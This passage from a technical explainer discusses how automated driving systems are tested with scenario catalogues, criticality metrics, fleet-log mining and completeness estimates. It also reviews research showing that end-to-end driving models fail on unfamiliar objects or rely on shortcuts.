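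Finally, a metric calculated after a run reflects both the difficulty of the scenario and how well the system drove. Take the 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second and give it to two systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Begins braking | Immediately | After 1 second |
| Deceleration | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Smallest gap | 7.5 m | 1.7 m |
| Lowest TTC | 1.9 s | 0.7 s |

With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, the scenario is critical if engineers use system B's run and uncritical if they use system A's. The same applies to recordings of human drivers, so a catalogue that keeps only the drives with the lowest TTC will favour situations in which somebody reacted late. It may leave out equally difficult situations that an attentive driver resolved early, and those could be the ones where an ADS would react late.

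### Better inputs and a wider selection

Engineers can fix some of these problems in simulation, where they know every object's true position and can calculate the metrics from it instead of from the system's own perception. The metrics then include the cyclist even if the ADS missed it. Engineers can also detect unnecessary braking this way. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² when the required deceleration is zero, they can select the run for that mismatch alone.

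On the road, the closest substitute is to process the stored sensor data again with a larger perception model, which doesn't have to work in real time and can use later images. If a cyclist becomes clearly visible two seconds after the car first missed them, the larger model can trace their path backwards. This works only if the car kept the data, so the fleet also needs a recording trigger that doesn't depend on the metric. The larger model may share some of the original's weaknesses, especially if developers trained both on similar images.

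Even correct detections contain measurement errors. If the gap is between 18 and 22 metres and the closing speed is between 9 and 11 metres per second, TTC lies between 1.6 and 2.4 seconds and the required deceleration between 1.8 and 3.4 m/s². Westhofen and colleagues suggest carrying such ranges through the calculation. Engineers could then select a scenario if any value in the range crosses the threshold, but this would produce more false alarms.

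Engineers can separate the difficulty of a scenario from how the system drives by calculating the metric at a fixed moment, such as when the other car starts to move over. Both systems in the table then get the same TTC of 2 seconds. Engineers can also run one reference driver through every scenario, as UN Regulation 157 does. Neither method is perfect in a closed-loop test, because a cautious system may already have left a larger gap before the chosen moment.

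Perception-aware measures weight errors by how much they matter. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides the metrics for deciding which objects matter into three groups, based on time, distance and the area that road users could reach. With such a metric, engineers can give a missed pedestrian near the car's path more weight than a missed parked car far behind it. This approach suits a modular stack better than an end-to-end model, which may not produce a list of objects to check. If engineers add a separate detector to produce one, they are measuring that detector, and the planner may respond to something else in the image.

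Measures of model uncertainty don't need a list of objects. For example, developers can train several copies of an end-to-end model from different random starting points and select the scenes in which the copies plan very different paths. These could include scenes that look easy to a person, or an ordinary cut-in by an unusual vehicle. But copies trained on the same data may all confidently make the same mistake, and this method would miss those scenes. To find out whether the measure helps, developers would have to compare the failures in the selected scenes with those in an equal number of scenes chosen at random or by TTC.

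Testing random scenes also helps guard against failures that a metric misses. Suppose a developer has a million recorded scenes, of which a metric selects 10,000 as critical. The developer tests all 10,000 and finds 20 failures, then tests 3,000 scenes drawn at random from the other 990,000 and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate among those 990,000 scenes could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. That would mean 990 failures, about 50 times as many as the developer found in the critical scenes, though many might be harmless, such as unnecessary braking on an empty road. Lowering the upper limit to 20 failures would take about 150,000 random tests with no failures.

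## How are scenarios missing from the catalogue found in fleet logs?

Developers use criticality metrics and random draws to choose among scenes they have already recorded and sorted. To find kinds of situation missing from the catalogue, they search the logs of cars on the road. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that developers can collect emergency reactions by the system and unexpected takeovers by the driver only from customers' cars.

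Suppose an ADS on a motorway brakes hard because a driver who missed an exit is reversing along the hard shoulder. If the catalogue has no such scenario, it might gain one like this:

1. The braking exceeds 4 m/s², so the car saves the last 20 seconds of data and uploads them.
2. Software on the developer's servers reconstructs the path of every road user in the clip.
3. More software tags whatever it recognises, such as "ego vehicle braking" and "no leading vehicle".
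4. None of the tags explains the braking, so the clip goes to an engineer.
5. The engineer watches it and names the situation "vehicle reversing on the hard shoulder".
6. A search of the other logs finds two more cases, making three in 2 million miles. The estimated exposure is 1.5 per million miles, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4.
7. Engineers add the scenario to the catalogue and choose its parameters, such as the reversing speed.

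The exposure in step 6 is probably too low, because the cars uploaded nothing when a reversing vehicle didn't make them brake.

Much of this work is manual. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual routine at driving companies, in which product managers study a reported failure and write a data requirement, then a data team collects and labels similar scenes. This often takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars per scenario. Researchers have tried to automate the search with rules, clustering and plain-language queries.

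### Rules over trajectories

*Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Manders and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule-based method from the institute TNO. Software first tags what each vehicle is doing, then looks for combinations of tags. It tags a vehicle as accelerating if its speed has risen enough over a short window, since acceleration at a single instant is too noisy. It detects the ego vehicle's lane changes from a jump in the distances to the lane lines, because a car that crosses its left line suddenly has that line on its right. Engineers could then define a cut-in as a vehicle that moves into the ego vehicle's lane and becomes its leader. To search for another category, they often need only a new combination of existing tags.

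Rules of this kind can be fairly accurate. In *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data and their Domain-Knowledge-Guided Clustering*, Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues (2026) marked by hand 119 changes of behaviour in the paths of 100 vehicles from the highD motorway recordings, then compared three automatic methods.

| Method | Correct detections | False detections | Missed changes |
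|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with adaptive thresholds | 109 | 38 | 10 |
| Unsupervised clustering | 86 | 199 | 33 |
| Peaks in a smoothed motion signal | 29 | 119 | 90 |

The rules found 92% of the changes, and 74% of their detections were correct. Clustering found 72% of the changes, and 30% of its detections were correct. The researchers think clustering would need much more varied data, because most vehicles on a motorway hardly change what they are doing.

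Rules detect only the scenarios an engineer has described, so new ones are in the data that no rule matches. De Gelder and colleagues, whose ten scenario categories missed about a quarter of the recorded moments in highD, also measured coverage by road user, as the share of vehicles coming near the ego vehicle that belong to at least one scenario. A stricter version also requires the scenario to apply while the vehicle is near.

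The reversing car shows why counting road users is useful. The catch-all category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", which leaves no time untagged in highD, would also cover the clip of the reversing car, so an engineer who checked only for untagged moments would miss it. Counting road users would still reveal the car as a nearby vehicle that belongs to no scenario.

### Clustering and anomaly detection

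Clustering software groups similar recordings without a list of categories, so engineers can look for groups they don't recognise. In the system that Roßberg and colleagues tested, a neural network compresses a few seconds of motion by up to nine vehicles into a short list of numbers. The software replaces this list with the nearest of 64 stored prototypes, and a second network reconstructs the motion from that prototype. Training adjusts the networks and prototypes to make the reconstruction more accurate. Recordings that share a prototype form a cluster.

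The researchers then created 50 altered lane-change scenarios by adding a distant car that had no effect on the ego vehicle. The extra car should not have changed the clustering, but only 6.8% of the altered scenarios stayed in their original cluster. The share rose to 56.8% when the team also trained the network to predict the ego vehicle's manoeuvre and how strongly each neighbour influenced it. So a cluster that looks new may just be a familiar situation with an extra car. The method can also miss a new situation, because it assigns every recording to one of the 64 prototypes, however badly it fits. A single reversing car among thousands of ordinary recordings could easily end up in the wrong cluster.

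Anomaly detection looks directly for scenes that fit badly. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026), a network predicts how vehicles will move, and scenes with unusual prediction errors count as anomalies. The data were 28,982 five-second scenes from one 640-metre stretch of American freeway. The anomalies fell into groups such as unstable following, sudden braking and abrupt lane changes. This suggests that the method picks out real dangers, but a motorway catalogue should already contain all three of these.

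Both methods use only the vehicles' motion. As *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* notes, clusters can cover the scenario space only as well as the chosen features describe it. Motion features cannot distinguish a trailer that blends into the sky from a clearly visible one that moves the same way.

### Searching in plain language

Engineers who suspect a gap can also describe the missing scenario in words and search the logs for it. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) turned this kind of search into a public test, the Argoverse 2 scenario-mining task. It has 10,000 descriptions, such as a vehicle turning left through the ego vehicle's path in the rain, and 1,000 driving logs of 15 to 20 seconds. A system must decide whether the situation occurs in a log, when it starts and ends, and which road users it involves. The main score, HOTA-Temporal, runs from 0 to 100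 and measures how well a system detects the right road users and tracks them consistently while the description applies.

One simple approach uses a vision-language model to compare the camera image of each tracked object with the description. This scored 17.2, lower than the 19.2 achieved by keeping every object of the right type and ignoring the rest of the description. An image of one car, without its surroundings or earlier positions, gives little information about how the car is interacting with other road users.

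Their own method, RefProg, goes back to rules. A language model translates the description into a short program of prewritten functions. For "cars accelerating while changing lanes", the program combines a function for accelerating with one for changing lanes. RefProg then runs the program on the reconstructed paths. It scored 50.1, and 64.8 with hand-labelled paths. Tracking errors therefore lowered its score by about 15 points, and most of the remaining shortfall must come from the programs and functions. For example, it failed on weather and lighting because it had no functions for them. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 53.4.

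*Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 entries from the 2026 competition. The best scored 38.50, about 12 points more than RefProg. RefProg scored only 26.27 on this leaderboard, so the two years' scores aren't comparable and don't show that the technology got worse.

AutoMine, a system from the carmaker Xiaomi, came third with 36.38. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*. They made the motion functions less sensitive to noise and added functions that query a vision-language model about things the paths don't contain, such as traffic lights, the road surface and attached cargo. Together, these changes raised the validation score from 24.04 to 31.46, more than any other improvement did. AutoMine also runs each program on real logs, summarises what it retrieves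 and corrects the program if the results look wrong. This catches errors such as searching for a car in front of a bicycle when the description puts the bicycle in front of the car.

AutoMine was the best entry at picking out the right moments, with a balanced accuracy of 77.21%. This is the average of two shares: the relevant moments that the system finds and the irrelevant ones that it rejects. Even so, a search for something rare would produce mostly false alarms. Take a situation that fills 1,000 of a million recorded moments:

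| Relevant moments found | Irrelevant moments rejected | Correct detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 77% | 770 | 229,770 |
| 55% | 99.4% | 550 | 5,994 |

Both rows average about 77%, but only one detection in 300 is correct in the first row and one in 12 in the second. Engineers would have to check the results by eye before using them to estimate exposure. Deng and colleagues automate part of this check with a vision-language model that reviews each match, and they discard the matches it doesn't confirm. That should remove many false alarms, but it could also remove real events that the model fails to recognize.

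Scale is another problem. The 1,000 logs contain about 4.2 hours of driving, which a fleet of a thousand cars records in 15 seconds. Davidson and colleagues considered RefProg too slow for real-world use, and *SMc2f* (2026) proposes a coarse-to-fine search partly for this reason. A faster search still doesn't help an engineer who doesn't know what to search for. Davidson and colleagues watched all the videos in the validation and test sets to find interactions that combinations of functions couldn't easily express.

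### When a model names the failures

A vision-language model can also propose the categories. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) starts with recordings of failures and no list of causes. The software selects frames around each failure that differ noticeably from one another. A vision-language model then describes what happened and suggests a cause. A language model sorts these explanations into categories several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one taxonomy. Finally, the language model assigns each failure to a category or marks it as an outlier.

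For robots doing kitchen tasks, the researchers could compare the taxonomy with eight types of failure defined by specialists. The taxonomy covered all eight and scored 0.958 out of 1 for overall alignment. The F1 score for assigning individual failures to categories was 85.5%. However, a language model judged the similarity between the two sets of categories, and it may share assumptions with the models that created the taxonomy. The explanations of individual failures were less reliable, matching the experts' in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of those with a real robot.

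For driving, Gupta and colleagues used 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses involving human drivers, because no failure logs from automated vehicles were publicly available. The categories included rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations at intersections, unsafe cut-ins and rarer problems such as poor visibility. These closely resembled the pre-crash typology of the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, but the researchers judged the match by inspection and gave no score.

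The software arrived at familiar crash types without any labels, which is encouraging, but its models have probably learned a great deal about road accidents from their training text. They can also group failures only by what they can put into words. Human drivers tend to fail in ways that already have names, but an end-to-end model might brake because of a pattern of shadows that nobody would think to mention. The explanation could then be "sudden braking for no visible reason", or a plausible but wrong reason, which the researchers acknowledge as a risk.

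Their experiment with an indoor robot is better evidence because a neural network guided the robot using camera images. The failure categories included collisions with thin protruding objects and featureless walls. The team collected 40,000 more training samples in places with such objects and walls, and the failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples spread evenly reduced it only to 34%. The categories therefore captured something that affected the network's performance, at least in a simulated office. A more direct test would be to change only the supposed cause in a recorded failure and see whether the failure disappears.

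Ma and colleagues categorize the failures of end-to-end driving models by cause. Experts describe the causes of a sample of failures, software clusters the descriptions into categories, and a vision-language model sorts new failures into them. The system then generates matching training videos. Retraining corrected 62.5% of the failures on a public dataset and 49.8% on a harder one from the carmaker Li Auto. A failure here means that the model's planned path would have hit a recorded road user, so these results don't show how the retrained models would drive in traffic. Some of the remaining failures may have causes outside the categories, so they are worth reviewing.

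### How much is still unseen?

However developers find new types, they need some idea of how many encounters the catalogue still misses. Imagine that engineers have sorted 100,000 randomly recorded events into types, and 12 of the types contain just one event each. The Good–Turing estimate, in the form given by *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015), is:

chance that the next event is of a new type = types seen once ÷ observations = 12 ÷ 100,000 = 0.012%

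This works because an event that is the only one of its type would have been of a new type if it had come last. That is true of 12 of the 100,000 events.

If the 100,000 events came from a million miles of driving, the fleet should meet unlisted types about 12 times in the next million. Multiplying that rate by the share of encounters that end in a crash gives *r*, the crash rate from situations outside the catalogue. If one in ten encounters led to a crash, *r* would be 1.2 crashes per million miles. If one in 10,000 did, it would be 0.0012. A developer can't tell from the estimate which is closer to the truth. The estimate is also only a total, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) stresses, so the 12 encounters might involve one missing type or a dozen.

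A type with only one recorded example is not well understood either. The same method estimates the chance that the next event belongs to such a type as 2 × (types seen twice) ÷ (observations). With nine types seen twice, that is another 0.018%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) develops this idea to measure how often machine-learning systems will meet conditions with too few examples to rely on.

The estimate depends heavily on how finely engineers divide the events. It is zero if they put all events into one type and 100% if they treat each event as its own type.

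In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) calculated how many recordings a developer needs to be 95% sure of having seen every scenario type that makes up at least 0.1% of traffic. The chance of missing a type that makes up exactly 0.1% is 0.999ⁿ in *n* recordings, which falls to 5% after about 3,000. But the recordings must also include every category already in the catalogue, so a finer catalogue, which has rarer categories, can require more recordings.

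| Categories in the catalogue | Recordings needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

By this standard, their training set of 9,841 recordings was complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 128. The team had no reliable way to decide which number was right. They had also balanced the data to include similar numbers of lane-change and lane-keeping examples, so the frequencies didn't match real traffic.

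Other measures of completeness also have limits. De Gelder and colleagues review one based on how precisely the data determine the distribution of scenario parameters, but this measure can never reach 100%. Another counts distinct sequences of manoeuvres, but nobody knows the total number of sequences. De Gelder and colleagues left the measurement of completeness to future research.

A more direct check is to freeze the catalogue and try to sort a new random sample of events into its categories. If all 3,000 events in a sample fit, then by the rule of three, the share of unlisted events is below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. This works only if the categories are specific, so a broad one such as "no leading vehicle" can't be used.

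### What the logs leave out

All these estimates assume that the data are a random sample, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) states explicitly. An archive of triggered clips is not a random sample, because it contains only events that match the chosen triggers. If the triggers are hard braking, driver takeovers and a short time to collision, an ADS that drives smoothly into an empty construction closure may upload nothing. Applied to such an archive, Good–Turing estimates the chance of a new type only among events that set off a trigger.

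Developers can also upload some driving at random, but this is a poor way to find rare events. A situation that occurs once in 50 million miles would come up about five times in 271 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo had driven by mid-2026. If triggers catch 40% of the cases and the search finds half of those, engineers can expect to find one, with about a one-in-three chance of finding none. Random uploads covering 0.1% of the driving would almost certainly miss all five. Developers need the triggers to find rare events and the random sample to estimate what share of ordinary driving the catalogue misses.

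Repeated recordings of one event can make the catalogue look more complete than it is. If 50 cars pass the same overturned lorry, that scenario type has 50 recordings and no longer counts as seen only once. Engineers should treat the 50 recordings as a single observation.

The software that was driving also affects what the logs contain. If its route planner avoided a difficult junction, the logs have no examples from that junction. If it stayed well behind cyclists, they have few close passes. A software update can change both behaviours, so a Good–Turing estimate from the old logs may not apply to the new version. With an end-to-end model, retraining can change many behaviours at once, and engineers can't identify the changes by reading the code. Wagener and colleagues add that some situations may not exist on the roads until automated vehicles create them, so experts have to put these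 into the catalogue by hand.

Because traffic also changes over time, *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (2020) proposes that developers keep uploading detailed driving data after approval. Assessors could use the data to find tests they had overlooked and to account for new kinds of vehicle.

### Sharing scenarios between organisations

One fleet's logs may contain scenarios that another's lack. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (2024) concludes that only a long-term international effort can supply enough data to assure Level 4 or 5 systems in complex environments. Scenario databases already exist, including Safety Pool, StreetWise, ADScene and scenario.center. But Op den Camp and de Gelder explain that organisations usually collect scenarios from one region or country, in their own format and often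 for one application.

SUNRISE, a European research project, dealt with the formats by building a "federation layer", a single point of access to many databases. Each host connects its database through a common interface, and a developer can then describe an ODD and search all the databases. SYNERGIES builds on this work. Besides its measures of joint coverage, it is developing measures of how representative the combined scenarios are. It is also developing tools that document each search, so an assessor can reconstruct how the developer chose the tests.

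Databases with a common interface can still have contents that aren't comparable. One might mark the start of a cut-in when the other car begins to drift and another when it crosses the line, which would give different gaps for the same event. Roßberg and colleagues describe such differences as a general problem with current extraction methods. They suggest starting a new scenario whenever the ego vehicle's required behaviour changes. Recordings don't show what the vehicle should have done, so the researchers have to use what it did.

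Exposure is harder to share than examples because estimating it requires both the number of recorded cases and the distance the cars drove. Op den Camp and de Gelder would calculate it from a continuous flow of data from vehicles that cover many kilometres. If a database received only selected clips, the total distance can't be recovered from them afterwards.

The shared scenarios also describe traffic independently of any particular ADS, so they don't record how a system failed or what its cameras captured. A developer who recreates the same traffic may find that their own end-to-end model drives through without difficulty, because the original failure depended on something in the camera images.

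## Do scenario parameters capture what an end-to-end model responds to?

An end-to-end model receives camera images, sometimes with radar or lidar (laser distance measurements), and even a concrete scenario leaves much of this data unspecified. Testing the scenario's parameters is enough only if the model responds to little else.

The sensor data in a concrete scenario depend on its parameter values, θ, and on everything else that affects the sensors, *n*, such as the light or the other car's paint. If the sensor data are *g*(θ, *n*) and the network is *f*, the planned path is *f*(*g*(θ, *n*)). A pass shows that the plan was safe for one pair of θ and *n*, but the probability of a crash in that scenario is an average over every *n* in the ODD.

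Developers train networks to ignore irrelevant detail, so most changes to *n* may have no effect. The few that change the network's behavior can still account for most of the risk. Suppose an ADS passes 1,000 simulated cut-ins at different speeds and gaps, all in clear daylight with ordinary cars. On the road, 1% of cut-ins involve an unusual-looking vehicle, such as a mirror-polished tanker, and the ADS fails half of those. Those failures alone give a rate of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5%, or 1 in 200. By the rule of three, the 1,000 passes put the failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for the visual conditions tested.

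| Tests | Chance of finding no failures |
|---|---|
| 1,000 cut-ins by ordinary cars | 100% |
| 1,000,000 cut-ins by ordinary cars | 100% |
| 1,000 cut-ins drawn at random from real traffic | 0.7% |
| 10 cut-ins by polished tankers | 0.1% |

If a model fails when a tanker cuts in, ten tests with tankers are more likely to reveal the failure than a million without them, but testers have to know that tankers matter. This problem is separate from the assumption that a model behaves similarly in scenarios with similar parameter values, since the cut-ins it fails may have exactly the same speeds and gaps as the ones it passes.

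### The Fail2Drive experiment

Experiments can measure how much real networks depend on such details. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, point out that benchmarks in the CARLA simulator usually test models on the kinds of scenario they trained on, so a good score may reflect memorisation. They built 100 pairs of routes, averaging 219 metres, in one large CARLA town. In each pair, one route contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other keeps the place and the traffic but makes a specific change, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The changes fall into 17 new scenario classes.

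Seven learned models drove the routes in closed loop, with three random seeds each. The last row of the table shows a driver that follows hand-written rules and receives the simulator's true data.

| Model | Main input | Success on standard routes | Success on changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
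| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | True simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The learned models' success rates fell by 22.8% on average. The comparison with the rule-based driver is weaker evidence against the learned models than it looks, because the researchers had extended that driver's rules to handle the new scenarios. Its score shows that a car can complete the routes, but not that hand-written rules cope better with unexpected situations. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested the same rule-based driver on a new obstacle, a vending machine sticking out into the lane. It hit the machine in all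 36 runs, although there was always room to pass.

The most striking failures involved closed roads. In one class, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the model should stop and wait until the simulator removes them after 60 seconds. Gerstenecker and colleagues scored each class by the harmonic mean of the success rate and the driving score. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by penalties for infractions. They focused on the four models that did well on the standard routes. On blocked roads, the combined score fell by 26.7% for TransFuser++ and 69.5% for PlanT 2.0. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to drive at full speed.

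In another class, a large wall stands across the road. Four of the five walls carry a life-size picture of a road, and all four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo planned a path along the road in one picture and correctly identified a vehicle in it. TransFuser++ also failed, although it uses lidar, which a picture doesn't affect.

These results are alarming, but other classes provide better evidence about scenario parameters. The standard route paired with each blocked road or wall has an open road, so the two routes require different behaviour. A catalogue without a blocked road is missing a functional scenario, and engineers can see that gap without knowing anything about neural networks. The more relevant classes keep the driving task roughly the same and change the object that the model has to respond to.

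| Group of classes | Standard route | Changed route | Average fall in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviour | Usually an open road | Blocked road, people walking in the lane | 53.6% |
| Steering round an object | Familiar parked car or roadworks | Unfamiliar object, odd parking angle, missing cones | 33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping | Pedestrian, braking car, stop sign | Animal, car without brake lights, defaced sign | 7.2% |
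| Ignoring a distraction | Usually no distraction | Roadworks outside the lane, crowd on the pavement | About 4% |

So the answer depends on the task. The small fall for slowing and stopping suggests that a test with a pedestrian is reasonable evidence about many other things that might cross the road, but the detectors in HiP-AD and TransFuser++ still responded better to animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer, than to pigs and crocodiles. For steering round objects, passing a test with a familiar obstacle was poor evidence that a model would avoid an unfamiliar one. The four models scored only 11 to 23 out of 100 on new obstacles, even large and clearly visible ones.

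Newer models score higher, but their success rates fall about as much when the routes are changed. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for five models that were not in the original comparison. The best, BridgeDrive, succeeded on 95.0% of the standard routes and 75.0% of the changed ones. TFv6, a successor to TransFuser++, fell from 93.3% to 70.7%, and BevAD from 83.3% to 68.7%. The average relative fall for the five was 22.0%, almost the same as for the original seven.

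### When the object positions are correct

PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every object from the simulator instead of processing images. Its success rate still fell further than that of any other model in the original comparison, so appearance can't be the whole cause.

CARLA's standard roadworks include traffic cones and a large warning sign. When the researchers removed the cones and left the sign, PlanT 2.0's score dropped from 100 to 0. When they removed the sign, TransFuser++ dropped from 33 to 0, while SimLingo fell only from 76 to 56. These results suggest shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that accompanied the right action in its training data but isn't the reason for that action. Here, the reason to steer round the roadworks is that they block the lane, with or without cones.

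The same shortcut can cause an unnecessary manoeuvre. PlanT 2.0 swerved for a single mailbox on the centre line, roughly where CARLA puts cones. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, had looked for such biases by moving, adding and removing objects in the model's input and observing how its predictions changed. The Fail2Drive runs confirmed PlanT 2.0's sensitivity to cones in closed loop. Other shortcuts concerned how other vehicles behave. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo crashed more often when an ordinary car took their right of way than when an emergency vehicle did, probably because only emergency vehicles do this in standard CARLA.

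These findings make the distinction between θ and *n* less clear. The number of cones is an ordinary scenario parameter that any simulator can vary, but nothing about the physics of avoiding roadworks would lead an engineer to expect a safe manoeuvre with six cones and a crash with none.

### One width, two results

Bulat and colleagues came closer to directly testing whether a parameter determines the outcome. They built sets of CARLA scenarios in which only one measured quantity varies, such as the width of the gap the car must drive through. The gap is between a vending machine and two street barriers in one set, and between two parked cars in another. The table gives the width at which each model's share of clean passes crosses 50%.

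| Model | Vending machine and barriers | Two parked cars |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 2.44 m | 3.38 m |
| TransFuser++ | 2.69 m | 2.79 m |
| TFv6 | 2.69 m | 2.84 m |
| BridgeDrive | 2.77 m | 2.90 m |
| HiP-AD | 2.85 m | 2.51 m |

SimLingo got through the narrowest gap between the machine and barriers but needed the widest gap between parked cars, and HiP-AD did the opposite. A catalogue entry that recorded only a free width of 2.8 metres would therefore not be enough to predict which model would get through. The sets of objects differ in shape and placement as well as appearance. Each model had only three runs at each width, so the exact figures are uncertain.

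In a second experiment, Bulat and colleagues kept the intrusion the same and varied the object. They placed 14 objects, one at a time, half a metre into the lane, leaving about 8 metres free. TFv6 passed 12 of them every time, including a playground slide and a trampoline, but failed to pass the vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each. Four other learned models and the rule-based driver passed nearly everything, apart from two late passes by BridgeDrive. As the researchers acknowledge, TFv6's four failures in 42 runs are too few to prove that the choice of object caused them, but the result is consistent with the earlier pattern.

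TFv6 also would not drive past a vending machine and two waste bins in 20 of 36 runs. This happened even in layouts where nothing entered the lane, and the model passed in every run only when the objects stuck out furthest. Engineers normally expect an obstacle to become harder to pass as it intrudes further, so they might have tested only that layout, recorded three passes and skipped the layouts they assumed were easier.

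### Passing without seeing the traffic

The evidence above covers failures that scenario parameters don't predict. A pass can also be misleading, because the model may do the right thing without responding to the other road users.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested this with DrivoR, a planner that normally uses cameras. They replaced its images of the current scene with compressed features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These features contain information about the road layout, and perhaps how busy the place tends to be, but nothing about the vehicles there now. They also gave the planner a navigation command and the car's own motion, then fine-tuned it to drive from these inputs.

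They used two main kinds of benchmark. In NAVSIMv1, the planner produces a four-second path from a single moment in a real recording, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in CARLA with 220 routes built around interactions with traffic.

| Information about the surroundings | NAVSIMv1 score (out of 100) | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|
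| Current camera images | 93.7 | 30.5% |
| Features from earlier drives | 91.1 | 9.5% |
| None | 72.9 | 2.4% |

On NAVSIMv1, the planner without current images scored within 2.6 points of the one with them. Löwens and colleagues found that the car's initial motion often indicated what it should do next. If the human driver had already begun to brake for a red light, the planner could continue braking without seeing the light. It also tended to drive cautiously, and a slow car rarely gets into trouble within four seconds. A newer version, NAVSIMv2, adds reactive traffic and a second stage with artificial views, but the scores were still close, at 46.7 with cameras and 45.0 without.

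The advantage of cameras was much larger on Bench2Drive, where every route starts from a standstill and lasts long enough for mistakes to matter. Even there, the planner without cameras completed all five routes on which another vehicle merges from a motorway slip road, because it had learned to slow down before the merge every time. In a test report, these would appear as five successful responses to a cut-in, although the planner had no information about the car cutting in. The same habit would probably be useless for a cut-in where there is no slip road.

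None of this shows that the camera-based DrivoR ignores traffic. In RealEngine, another simulator, the planner scored 53.8 with cameras and 28.1 with memories in safety tests with artificially inserted road users. But a high NAVSIM score can't distinguish a planner that responds to traffic from one that relies on what usually happens at that spot. Closed-loop testing alone doesn't ensure a clear distinction either. In HUGSIM, a third simulator whose routes are mostly straight, the scores were 36.4 with cameras and 32.2 without. The scenario has to require a response that the planner could not have guessed. One simple check is to repeat a cut-in test that the ADS passed, this time without the other car, and see whether it still brakes.

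Researchers had seen earlier versions of this problem. Löwens and colleagues trace it to nuScenes, a dataset on which older open-loop benchmarks measured how far a planned path strayed from the human driver's. A small network called AD-MLP scored competitively there without images, using only the car's past path, its current motion and a navigation command. Ego-MLP then did well even without the past path. On another dataset, nuPlan, a planner that mostly followed the centre of the lane and largely ignored other vehicles also got a high open-loop score.

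The underlying mistake is often called causal confusion. A model that learns by imitation can come to rely on a by-product of the driver's decision instead of its cause. The usual example is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the light is visible in the training images, a network can predict braking very accurately from it. But when the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may never brake. Open-loop tests don't reveal the fault, because the light in the recording still comes on whenever the human driver brakes.

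Scoring rules can also reward the wrong response. When Bulat and colleagues narrowed the gap between the two parked cars until no car could safely pass, SimLingo touched the cars in all 12 runs and averaged a driving score of 52.2. The drivers that correctly stopped in all 12 runs scored between 37.8 and 40.6, because stopping left most of the route unfinished.

### The case for black-box testing

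Defenders of scenario testing can reply that Fail2Drive is a set of scenario tests. It exposed the painted-wall and missing-cone failures by putting the whole system into a situation and watching what it did. This method works for any architecture, because a collision does the same harm whether the system is modular or end-to-end. It also catches errors that component tests would miss. For example, TransFuser++'s detector would have passed a component test on the blocked road, because it correctly detected the vehicle there.

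Modular stacks also have the many-inputs problem. They normally use a trained network to find objects, and that network's output depends on the image. If the network misses the polished tanker, even a good planner will plan for an empty road. Scenario catalogues based on vehicle motion have had this weakness since developers began using learned perception.

A modular stack makes the weakness easier to investigate, because engineers can test the detector and the planner separately. If the object list is right, the tanker's polish can't affect the planner. But PlanT 2.0 shows that a learned planner can pick up shortcuts even from a perfect object list, so how the planner was made matters as well as whether the stack has interfaces.

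Examiners can pass a person after one drive in one town, without checking that the person avoids cars of every colour, because they know a great deal about how human drivers generalise. Somebody who steers round a parked car will also steer round a parked ice-cream van. The Fail2Drive results for unfamiliar obstacles show that testers can't assume the same of a network. They may be able to establish it for a particular network, but they need evidence before they can justify an equally short test.

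Perhaps the strongest part of the defence is that every failure in Fail2Drive can be described. "Road fully blocked" and "roadworks without cones" can each become a scenario or an extra parameter, which the next version of the system will have to pass. Under ISO 21448, unknown hazardous scenarios are supposed to become known ones in this way. No catalogue is complete at the start, but it doesn't need to be if the method keeps improving.

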